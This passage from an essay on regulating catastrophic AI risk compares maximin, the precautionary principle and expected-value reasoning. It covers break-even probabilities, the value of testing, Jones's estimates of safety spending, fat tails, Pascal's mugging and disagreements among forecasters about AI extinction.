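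Rarity limits the use of maximin, but other cautious rules can still apply. With a range of 1% to 5%, the regulator can use maxmin expected utility, under which release is worth at least 450 and holding at least 830. Caution can also be defended when the probabilities are known. Lara Buchak's *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes two reasons for attending to the worst case. Ambiguity aversion leads people to choose pessimistically when they lack precise probabilities, while risk avoidance leads them to give extra weight to bad outcomes even when they know the probabilities exactly. A risk-avoidant regulator who knew that the chance of danger was exactly 1% might hold the model, although release has a slightly higher expected value. This would still be a kind of probability argument, because it relies on the 1% figure.

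### A rough test

Sunstein proposes a rough cost-benefit test for maximin. A regulator asks how bad the worst case is compared with the other bad outcomes, and what people lose by avoiding it. In one of his examples, a new technology would bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million a year at worst. Maximin would require the government to ban it. A ban would be foolish if the government can easily afford to lose $10 million, and the regulator can see this without knowing any probabilities.

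The test favours holding in the regulator's table. Compared with release, holding improves the worst result by 9,500 and gives up 100 of the best result. Compared with holding, a ban improves the worst result by only 500 and gives up another 900 of the best. These comparisons are meaningful only if the regulator can say how much worse one outcome is than another, as well as which is worse. This is difficult if one outcome is extinction and the other is a decade without new medicines.

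The test also reveals a problem with applying maximin to one danger at a time. Sunstein imagines a society facing many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and an equal number of lesser but still extremely bad hazards, some of which have a 90% chance of happening. If the society pays whatever it takes to eliminate even one of the catastrophes, it may have nothing left for the very likely hazards. Similarly, a government that spent its whole safety budget on runaway AI would have nothing left in that budget for ordinary cyberattacks.

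This is a sensible way to use the table when probabilities are missing, but we still need to think about them. The 9,500 outweighs the 100 only if we assume that the danger is not extremely unlikely. If the chance were one in a billion, holding the model would waste 100. Sunstein admits that no simple rule settles the hardest cases, but he thinks it reasonable to take strong protective measures against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability if waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He says that such measures would help us sleep better and that if we take too many of them, "so be it", which is surprising because he has just described how a society could ruin itself with precautions.

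### A formal limit on precaution

The precautionary principle has many versions besides Gardiner's. The most cited is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Stefánsson considers this close to a truism, since no reasonable person would demand full certainty before acting. The risk researcher Terje Aven has stated a stronger version, under which people should either take precautions or not carry out an activity if its consequences could be serious and are scientifically uncertain. He does not limit the precautions to cost-effective ones.

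Building on work by the philosopher Martin Peterson, Stefánsson proves that strong versions conflict with ordinary ideas about trade-offs. His proof needs only judgements about which outcomes are more likely than others, but it is easier to follow with invented numbers. Consider three principles:

1. **Caution.** If one option is sufficiently more likely than another to cause the same catastrophe, choose the other, whatever the ordinary benefits. Let "sufficiently" mean by at least one percentage point.
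2. **Trade-offs.** A large enough benefit can make up for some small increase in the chance of catastrophe. Let a cure for a serious disease make up for a tenth of a percentage point.
3. **Transitivity.** If B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.

Suppose a developer has designed eleven versions of a model, and the regulator will allow only one. Version 1 has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Version 2 has a 1.1% chance but would cure one disease, version 3 has a 1.2% chance but would cure two, and so on up to version 11, which has a 2% chance and would cure ten. The trade-off principle implies that each version is at least as good as the one before it, and transitivity then implies that version 11 is at least as good as version 1. But the principle of caution implies that version 1 is better, because version 11's chance of causing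 a catastrophe is one percentage point higher. The three principles contradict each other, so the regulator has to give one up.

A defender might replace the difference with a ceiling, and choose an option whose chance of catastrophe is under, say, 1% over one whose chance is above it. This avoids the contradiction with transitivity, but Stefánsson shows that it has another problem. Suppose a regulator approves ten separate models, each with a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe. Together they have a chance of nearly 2%, so the regulator should not have approved all ten, even though each approval was correct by itself. In his own example, an official who licenses farm chemicals would have to consider at once every chemical for which anyone might ever seek approval, which is impossible. Keeping a running total would be more practical, but then whether a new model was approved would depend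 on how many others had been submitted before it.

Defenders of the principle can respond to this result in several ways. They can reject trade-offs and refuse any increase in catastrophic risk, however large the benefit. Stefánsson finds this too implausible to discuss seriously, and many defenders of precaution agree. Defenders can also reject transitivity, though few philosophers want to. They can limit the principle to cases where nobody can tell which option is more likely to cause a catastrophe, or treat it as advice about what to believe or how to frame a decision rather than as a rule for making the final choice. The philosopher Daniel Steel, who defends the principle, reads the result as a list of the ordinary assumptions that the principle's supporters must give up.

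Appealing to deep uncertainty does not avoid the problem. Stewart proves a similar result without using transitivity or assuming that people can compare every pair of likelihoods or rank every pair of outcomes. The proof requires only one case in which it is acceptable to choose an option that is sufficiently more likely to cause a catastrophe. The cautious principle forbids that choice, so the contradiction follows almost immediately. The result is most useful for showing that the dispute is about whether any benefit could justify a substantial increase in catastrophic risk. People who continue to support AI research while believing that it increases the risk of extinction appear to think that some benefits could.

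### Does international law require precaution?

Some lawyers think governments have already committed themselves to precaution. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They concede that there is no scientific consensus on the probability, and base their argument on most experts agreeing that it is above zero.

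Druzin and colleagues begin by claiming that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law. They see no reason to confine it to the environment, because it appears in treaties on climate, biodiversity and chemicals, and courts have applied it to public health. They then argue that it can oblige states to act. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked precaution to due diligence, the duty of states to take reasonable care that activities under their control do no harm. The chamber said this duty applies where the evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". Finally, Druzin and colleagues connect the principle to the right to life. Human rights bodies have held that states must protect people from foreseeable threats, including those that private companies create and those that never materialise.

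There are three versions of the principle in this literature, and they have very different consequences for AI:

- **Permission.** A state may restrict a dangerous activity before anyone has proved harm. A government could use this to defend an AI law against a complaint that it breaks trade rules.
- **Duty.** A state must take appropriate measures against a serious threat even though the science is uncertain.
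- **Reversed burden of proof.** Nobody may carry out the activity until they have shown that it is safe.

The argument needs governments to have a duty to regulate AI. Permission is too weak, because a government could choose not to use it. A reversed burden of proof would be more than enough, since it would keep AI products off the market until their developers understood the dangers, including any danger of extinction. Druzin and colleagues find this reversal logical for AI, but admit that it lacks sufficient international support. In a 2010 case about pulp mills on the River Uruguay, the International Court of Justice said that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof under the treaty in dispute.

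The words of the Rio Declaration don't establish a duty either. They rule out one excuse for delay, but a government might have others, such as the cost of a measure or doubts about whether it would work. The duty has to come from due diligence or the right to life, and the authorities are divided there. Druzin and colleagues themselves cite a legal scholar who confines the principle to the environment, and a 2006 World Trade Organization panel that found no authoritative ruling making it general law. The human rights cases they cite concern dangers such as waste sites and reservoirs close to people's homes. A court would have to extend these cases a long way to cover AI, because people don't agree on how AI would cause extinction, whereas everyone understands how a reservoir can kill people who live below it.

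The International Court of Justice strengthened part of the argument in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. Chatham House's *The ICJ's climate ruling* (2025) explains that the court treated the duties to prevent significant environmental harm and to cooperate as customary law, which binds even states that have not signed the climate treaties. In the official UN text, the judges agreed with the law of the sea tribunal that due diligence must be "more severe for the riskier activities". According to *Climate*, a summary by the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), they also held that a lack of absolute scientific certainty does not excuse inaction.

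The opinion is less helpful on precaution itself. ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), from a network of environmental lawyers, describes the precautionary principle as one of the court's guides for interpreting other obligations. The judges also had extensive scientific evidence of harm from greenhouse gases. A state accused of neglecting the risks of AI could accept everything the court said about climate change and still deny that extinction from AI is plausible enough to require action.

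Even if the duty exists, it may not require much. Due diligence is a duty to make appropriate efforts, and a state might satisfy it by assessing the risks, supervising developers and sharing information with other governments. Druzin and colleagues resist limiting the duty by a full cost-benefit analysis. They accept only a test of cost-effectiveness, under which a state looks for the cheapest way to reach a given level of safety without asking whether that level is worth the expense. In support, they cite Sunstein's earlier book *Laws of Fear* (2005), where he accepted a large margin of safety against catastrophes of unknown probability. Under his more recent test, however, a government must consider what people would lose by avoiding the worst case. A government that followed that test, held dangerous models for examination and refused to ban them would have a good claim to have shown due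 diligence.

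## Can expected value alone justify strict safety measures?

A regulator can be cautious without any special rule for worst cases. Let p be the probability that the new model is dangerous. Replacing w with p in the Hurwicz formulas gives expected values of 1,000 − 11,000p for release, 900 − 1,400p for holding and 0 for a ban. Release is best if p is below about 1.04%, holding if p is between 1.04% and 64.3%, and a ban if p is higher.

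A regulator who is 98% sure that the model is safe should still hold it back. Holding has an expected value of 872, compared with 780 for release, because it sacrifices little value if the model is safe and prevents a large loss if it isn't.

### Break-even probability

The 1.04% is a break-even probability, the probability of harm at which a measure's expected benefit equals its expected loss. Compared with releasing the model, holding it gives up 100 if it is safe and saves 9,500 if it is dangerous. The break-even probability is the first number divided by the sum of the two, or 100/9,600. It would fall to about 0.1% if a dangerous model did ten times as much harm, and rise to about 3.1% if the loss from delay were 300 instead of 100.

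People who disagree about how likely a danger is can often agree on a safety measure. If one official puts the chance of harm at 3% and another at 50%, both should withhold the model as long as both estimates are above the break-even point, where withholding and releasing it have equal expected value. They need an exact figure only if their estimates fall on different sides of that point.

Stricter measures need separate arguments. Compared with holding the model, a ban gives up 900 more if the model is safe and saves only 500 more if it is dangerous, so a ban is better only when the chance of danger exceeds 64.3%. If the regulator could only release the model or ban it, a ban would be better whenever that chance exceeded about 9.1%. An advocate of a ban therefore has to show that no milder measure would remove most of the danger.

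*Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* gives a reason for the regulator to go by expected value. Zhao argues that we should think of each decision as part of a long series, and that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer that we choose the option with the highest expected value every time. This is persuasive for a regulator who will license hundreds of models, since the gains on most of them can offset a loss on one. It is less persuasive for extinction, because there would be no later decisions to make up for the loss.

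### What a test is worth

Suppose the chance of danger is 5%, so that holding is worth 830 and release 450. Before choosing, the regulator can run an instant and perfect test. The test has a 95% chance of showing that the model is safe, in which case the regulator releases it and gains 1,000. Otherwise the regulator bans it and gets 0. The test raises the expected value from 830 to 950, so the regulator should give up as much as 120 to run it. Economists call this difference the value of information.

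Information has this value only if it might change the decision. If the chance of danger were 0.1%, the regulator would release the model without a test and would almost always be right, so even a perfect test would be worth only 10.

Real tests miss some dangerous models, and their value falls quickly as they miss more. Suppose a test never flags a safe model as dangerous but misses one dangerous model in ten. If a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, the test is worth 70. If the test misses one in five, it is worth only 20, because a model that passes still has a 1.04% chance of being dangerous. This is exactly the break-even point, where the regulator has no more reason to release the model than to hold it.

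### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

Information is most useful before an irreversible action. If the regulator could recall a dangerous model after it had done only 600 of harm, release would be better than holding unless the chance of danger was above 50%. Holding is attractive at a 2% chance in the original table because nobody can undo the 10,000 of harm.

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered wilderness that a developer could build on now or later but could never restore. If people may learn more about the land's value, leaving it alone for now has an additional benefit. The OECD calls this benefit quasi-option value and defines it as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. Arrow and Fisher's decision-maker maximised expected value and took future learning into account,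 and they did not assume that anyone disliked risk.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies the idea to AI. In its model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. The model assumes an initial 20% chance that the new technology is disastrous, in which case the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. If it comes, half the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. With each year that passes without a disaster, the chance that the technology is disastrous falls, reaching about 13% after ten years and 8% after twenty.

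Even a planner who is neutral about risk should introduce the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it would do the least harm. If the old technology grows by 2% a year, the best path takes about 40 years to reach every sector when the new one grows by 2.6%, and almost 60 years when it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth slows the rollout because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that more capable technology does more damage in a disaster, and because a few years' delay matters less if the benefits will keep growing for a long time.

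Their planner learns about the danger over time, even if nobody uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harms only through use. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but, with probability p, is harmful and also causes damage of 4 in each. Without any learning, people should use it only if p is below 25%. Now suppose that full use in the first period reveals whether it is harmful, that people can then stop, and that the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. The expected value of trying it is (1 − 4p) + 0.9(1 − p), which is positive if p is below about 39%. If nobody can undo the adoption, immediate use by everyone is optimal under Gans's formula only if p is below about 15%.

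These models suit different harms. Gans has in mind job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which a society can notice, survive and correct. Nobody can learn from human extinction after it happens, so learning from the use of AI helps with that danger only if smaller accidents give warning of it.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both ways of learning. They recommend that the regulator cap how fast a company may scale up an irreversible technology, and tighten or relax the cap as evidence arrives. The cap gives the best guaranteed result against a company that may know more than the regulator and may care less about the harm. It also keeps open the option of stopping later.

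Waiting is worth even more if somebody uses the time to make the technology safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, stronger models and safety research. At full speed the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a figure Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In one version the laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research, then develops stronger models at the normal pace. This cuts the chance of catastrophe to 8% and reduces the value customers get from five years of services by 13%. The result depends on safety research being reasonably productive, which nobody has measured. A pause without safety research still leaves the existing models in use, with whatever danger they pose.

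### Jones on how much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) applies expected value to the overall risk of extinction from AI. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American GDP per person. Jones compares this with the response to Covid-19, in which the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a disease that had a mortality rate of around 0.3%.

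The willingness to pay is only part of the answer, because spending might not work. In Jones's model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk. The danger arrives once, at the end of a period of about ten years, and anyone who survives it enjoys the rest of their life. The person should spend until another dollar on safety does no more good than another dollar of consumption. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, the best share satisfies

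s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

where η is the percentage by which the risk falls if spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk of extinction, and v is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. Jones first tries deliberately low values of 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for v. These give 0.018, or spending of about 1.8% of GDP.

The full model gives a much higher figure. With Jones's baseline assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the answer.

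| Assumption | Baseline | Changed to | Best spending (% of GDP a year) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Risk of extinction without spending | 1% | 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk of extinction without spending | 1% | 2% | 23.2 |
| Share of the risk that any amount of spending could remove | 50% | 20% | 5.9 |
| Share of that removable risk that one full year's GDP would remove | 50% | 20% | 7.2 |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million | 8.3 |
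| Time until the danger arrives | 10 years | 20 years | 10.2 |
| Future people who count | None | As many as are alive now | 29.5 |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from ranges, such as 0% to 2% for the risk. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations. One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson, 2026). In the other third, the best level was zero, mostly when the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. With the other assumptions at their baseline values, Jones's approximate formula implies that it is best to spend nothing if the risk is below about a third of 1%.

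Jones makes a strong case that a modest probability can justify large sums, even for people who care only about those now alive. His least supported estimate is how effective the spending would be. Nobody knows whether spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk or almost none of it, and it is hard to see how anyone could hire enough competent safety researchers at short notice, even with hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The 8.1% is also an average of the best budgets for many different scenarios. A government has to choose one budget without knowing which scenario it faces, and the best choice could be higher or lower than 8.1%.

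The calculation also assumes that AI will be developed. It supports spending on safety research, but not necessarily a pause or a ban, which would give up some of AI's benefits. Those benefits may include longer lives, and in an earlier paper Jones found that people might reasonably accept fairly large risks of extinction if AI reduced ordinary mortality. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects instead that such models assume a superintelligence with the wrong goals would harm people, without analysing whether it would have an incentive to.

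### When the rarest losses dominate

Jones uses a single probability for a single disaster. Many dangers come in a range of sizes, and the expected loss may then depend mostly on the sizes people know least about. Suppose the chance of losing 10 is 1 in 10, of losing 100 is 1 in 50, of losing 1,000 is 1 in 250, and of losing 10,000 is 1 in 1,250. These add 1, 2, 4 and 8 to the expected loss, so the rarest event accounts for more than half of the total of 15. If someone then points out a 1 in 6,250 chance of losing 100,000, the total more than doubles.

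Statisticians say such a distribution has a fat tail, meaning that extreme events are much more common than under a bell curve. People's heights have a thin tail, so nobody is nine feet tall, but the death tolls of wars and pandemics have fat tails.

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that fat tails are hard to avoid when we learn about a danger from limited evidence. Even if outcomes follow a bell curve, we have to estimate how wide the curve is, and allowing for the possibility that it is wider than our records suggest makes the tail of our forecast fatter. As an example, he combined 22 studies of how the climate responds to carbon dioxide and added a rough allowance for gases escaping from thawing soils. He estimated a 5% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by more than 10°C, and a 1%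 chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain".

In Weitzman's model, the harm from worse and worse disasters grows faster than their probability shrinks. If nothing limits the losses, people should be willing to give up any amount of present consumption for one more guaranteed unit in the future. He called this result the dismal theorem.

Putting a limit on the losses removes the infinity, and there must be some limit, since nothing can be worse than losing everything. Weitzman sets one by assuming that consumption cannot fall below a level at which people die, which he calculates from the value of a life. If a life is worth a hundred years of consumption, this floor is about 1% of today's consumption. If civilisation is at stake and is worth ten times as much per person, the floor is about 0.1%. But the answer then depends heavily on a floor that nobody knows how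 to set.

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), the climate economist William Nordhaus accepts that the choice of distribution is important but finds that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations do not meet. His reply does not refute Weitzman's broader warning that an analyst who leaves out the extreme cases because the evidence about them is poor may be leaving out most of the expected loss.

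The worst outcome for AI is easier to name than the worst outcome for the climate, but just as hard to value. Jones limits his estimate by counting only people now alive. When he adds an equal number of future people, the optimal spending almost doubles, and some philosophers would count trillions of future people. An advocate who uses expected value therefore has to state whose lives the calculation includes, because that choice may matter more than the probability.

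### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

If the possible harm is large enough, the break-even probability becomes too small for anyone to test. Suppose a dangerous model would do 10 trillion units of harm instead of 10,000. Holding a model is then better than releasing it unless the chance that it is dangerous is below about 1 in 100 billion. No test could show that the chance is that low, so the probability argument requires the regulator to hold every model for which nobody has ruled out the disaster, just as a possibility argument would.

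Philosophers illustrate the problem with a story called Pascal's mugging. A stranger with no weapon asks for your wallet and threatens to use magic powers to harm a vast number of people if you refuse. You don't believe him, but you can't be certain that he is lying. If he makes the threat large enough, handing over the wallet seems to have the higher expected value. Decision theorists use the word "fanaticism" for the view that a tiny probability of a sufficiently large gain is always better than a modest gain for certain. Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that the same problem arises for large losses. Barrett adds in *In Defence of Moderation* that a fanatic would in practice have to spend all their time pursuing tiny probabilities of infinite value.

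One solution, which the philosopher Bradley Monton defended in 2019, is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. This matches how most of us live, but it is hard to turn into a precise rule. An official could split a one-in-a-thousand danger into a thousand scenarios, each with a one-in-a-million chance, and ignore them all. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the rule either still gives fanatical advice or leads people to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

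Hayden Wilkinson defended fanaticism in 2022 by arguing that the alternatives are worse. In a simple version of the argument, a 99.999% chance of saving a million lives seems better than saving one life for certain. It then seems better to reduce the probability by another thousandth of a percent of its current value and multiply the number of lives by a million again. After about 1.4 million such steps, the chance of saving anyone is one in a million. Someone who rejects the final gamble has to reject one of the steps or give up transitivity. Wilkinson accepts the gamble. I would not want a minister to accept it, but it is hard to say which step the minister should refuse.

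Leading estimates of AI risk are too high for this problem to apply. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Even the 1% that Jones uses is far above the risks people ordinarily ignore. If these estimates are anywhere near correct, a government that takes AI risk seriously is no more fanatical than a homeowner who buys fire insurance.

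The problem can return when a single measure reduces the risk by very little. Suppose a reporting rule lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion. With eight billion people alive, it saves eight lives on average, worth $80 million at the American rate. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis can deal with that. But if an advocate also counts trillions of future people, almost any rule passes, even one whose effect on the risk nobody could ever detect.

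### The case for benefit-cost analysis

Phillips-Robins (2022) proposed that American agencies use expected value for catastrophic risks despite these problems. *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, an essay published by the Institute for Law and AI, recommends changes to Circular A-4, the White House's guidance on how agencies should analyse new rules. Phillips-Robins wants agencies to quantify and weigh the benefits and costs of such rules, and rejects the precautionary principle as an alternative.

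Phillips-Robins's first reason is that policymakers cannot avoid probabilities. An official who does nothing about a danger is betting that it is not worth preventing. He therefore considers deep uncertainty "an incoherent concept" in practical policymaking. This goes too far because, as Sunstein argued against Friedman, a choice can imply a probability that nobody has any reason to believe. Phillips-Robins answers that officials should then make better estimates, which is good advice where better evidence exists.

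Phillips-Robins's practical reasons are stronger. Some are familiar objections to worst-case rules. Such rules would reject a drug that could save thousands of lives because of a 0.001% chance that trials had missed a serious danger, and they give no guidance when either choice could lead to catastrophe. He also thinks that if defenders of precaution need a rough probability to decide which threats are credible, they might as well use it to compare benefits and costs.

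He also points out that no policy removes every chance of a pandemic, so an official cannot use a rule about worst cases to decide which vaccines to fund or how much to spend. Finally, he thinks an attempt to replace benefit-cost analysis would probably fail because the method is so well established in American government.

An agency can give up the precautionary principle without becoming less careful. In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, Tomasik argues that expected value already favours developing a radically new technology slowly. If the technology works, people can enjoy it for a very long time, so they lose little by waiting, whereas a mistake could be permanent. He adds that careful developers cannot wait too long if less careful ones might overtake them.

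Phillips-Robins concedes that expected-value estimates can mislead. Fat tails may produce absurdly large expected losses, and any limit an analyst puts on them is somewhat arbitrary. Focusing on tiny probabilities of enormous harm may also draw attention away from problems that are almost certain to kill people. He suggests that the larger the benefit an estimate claims, the less credible it should be. A claim that a policy will save ten lives may be plausible, while a claim that it will save billions suggests an error in the analysis. But he also tells agencies not to dismiss a danger merely because its probability falls below an arbitrary threshold.

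His solution is to require a convincing explanation in words alongside the numbers, which is similar to requiring a credible mechanism in careful possibility arguments. An agency could order tests of a new AI model because a 2% chance of disaster exceeds the break-even probability. If it wanted to ban the model because of a one-in-a-billion chance, it would also have to explain how the disaster could happen and why the ban would make it less likely.

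## Are probability estimates of AI catastrophe good enough to use?

An agency that weighs benefits against costs can estimate the probability of road accidents or food poisoning by counting past cases. For a catastrophe caused by AI, it can only ask people who have thought about the subject, and their answers differ widely. In a 2023 study, the median sceptic initially put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.1%, while the median member of a more worried group put it at 25%. A safety measure with a break-even probability of 1% would be a waste of money by the sceptics' estimate but well worth its cost by the other group's.

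### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that governments should not use any of these numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay for their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they accept that such forecasts may interest academics or help private companies. But a government has to justify its restrictions to the people they burden. If it forbids a company to release an open model, which anyone could download and modify, the company can reasonably ask where the probability of disaster came from. Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster could answer with past cases, a theory or personal judgement, but that none of these is good enough for estimating the probability of extinction.

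Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the past accidents of similar drivers. Someone has to decide which drivers count as similar, but that choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. To estimate the risk of extinction from AI, people have looked to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. This seems right, at least for precise figures. The extinction of large mammals after humans arrived shows that a more intelligent species can be fatal to others, but those mammals had not designed humans, as we would design AI.

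Astronomers can also use theory to estimate the chance of an asteroid impact larger than any they have seen. They have observed thousands of small impacts and have a physical model of how frequency falls with size. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some researchers have predicted when AI will match human abilities by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is doubtful, and even if it is correct, it doesn't help estimate the chance that people will lose control of AI.

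That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran it, asking experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, about threats to humanity. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Participants explained their figures mostly with stories, such as one in which an AI cools the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kills everyone.

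People often trust a forecaster who can't explain a prediction but has usually been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record could justify this trust for predictions of extinction, because someone who is good at predicting elections has not shown any skill at predicting alien landings. They add that scoring forecasts is a poor way to detect people who exaggerate small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1%. The two forecast separate sets of events, whose probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Under a common scoring rule, the more accurate forecaster would need around a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of being ahead.

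That number is misleadingly large because the forecasters get different events, most of which have nothing to do with small risks. If both answered the same questions, and the true probabilities ranged evenly from 0% to 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough. That is a lot of rare events to wait for, but not an impossible number. The point about alien landings is harder to answer, because the thousand questions would be about things like floods and bank failures, and someone who is excellent at forecasting those could still be hopeless at forecasting AI risks.

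Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it, and in some circles a high estimate shows commitment to the cause. They mention that other biases might lower estimates, but set these aside because they think anyone who wants to restrict other people's freedom has to prove the case for it.

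### Is it better to leave the numbers out?

Officials who refuse to give a number still have to judge how serious the risk is. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, an economist at FRI, points out that recent policy debates on AI already assume the risk is big enough to matter. Hardly anyone in those debates states the belief they start from.

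When Lina Khan chaired America's Federal Trade Commission, she called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor use this as evidence that people interpret the same number in very different ways. It can equally be used as evidence for stating numbers, because without hers, nobody would have known that her optimism was compatible with a 15% chance of doom.

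Numbers also expose contradictions. Suppose a minister puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million. She also thinks there is a 1% chance that someone will use AI to shut down the national power grid, and says that such an attack would raise her estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. These beliefs can't all be right. The possibility of a grid attack alone makes the overall chance at least 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000. If she had said "negligible", "unlikely" and "worrying" instead, nobody could have caught the mistake.

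Defenders of forecasting also point to its successes with events that have no obvious precedent. On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 stood at 34% in mid-December 2021 and reached 70% on 11 February 2022, when some commentators were still confidently predicting that it would not. Russia invaded on 24 February. But these forecasters had two advantages that people who forecast extinction lack. They could follow reports of troops gathering at the border, and they would learn fairly soon whether they were right.

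A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a more damaging objection. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is low, or that restricting AI development would make it worse. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to reject such restrictions, which they say are likely to increase existential risk. They could answer that comparing the risk under two policies requires less evidence than estimating its exact level, just as we can know that a helmet makes a cyclist safer without knowing how often cyclists crash. That is true, but supporters of restrictions can make comparisons too, and then both sides have to argue about what each policy would do. The reader also asked why governments should prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible, without also checking that those policies help if the risk is high.

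Another reader noticed that a single probability of doom doesn't show how much a policy would reduce the risk, which is the fall from p to q in the probability argument. For an asteroid, p is the chance of an impact if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such natural baseline, because companies already try to make their products controllable so they can sell them, and it is unclear how much of this work forecasters assume. An official who hears "5%" may not know whether it is closer to p or to q, and needs to know the difference between them.

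Narayanan and Kapoor's wider view of AI relies little on probabilities of extinction. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compared AI with electricity and the internet, and rejected the idea that it is a separate and possibly superintelligent species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) called advanced AI transformative and said they expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to test for it regularly. They treat alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, as only one defence among several, and want much more effort put into making society resilient.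 These views are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's advice in 2024 to forecast milestones in AI's progress rather than extinction.

### What narrows the gap between forecasters?

If the estimates were merely careless, discussion should improve them. FRI has tested this twice. In its 2022 tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters had incentives to share their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months neither group had materially changed the other's views.

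FRI then chose people who disagreed strongly about AI and had them work together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. There were eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven "concerned" participants, all experts in relevant fields. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives these median answers:

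| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---:|---:|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

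Eight weeks of discussion reduced the gap from 250-fold to about 170-fold, and many participants said that something other than the arguments had changed their minds. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's case well. Both groups also expect AI to become powerful. Their estimates are much closer when the question covers a thousand years and includes harms short of extinction, such as a large fall in population or very low well-being, so much of the dispute is about speed. The sceptics start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group starts from what happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived and is more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

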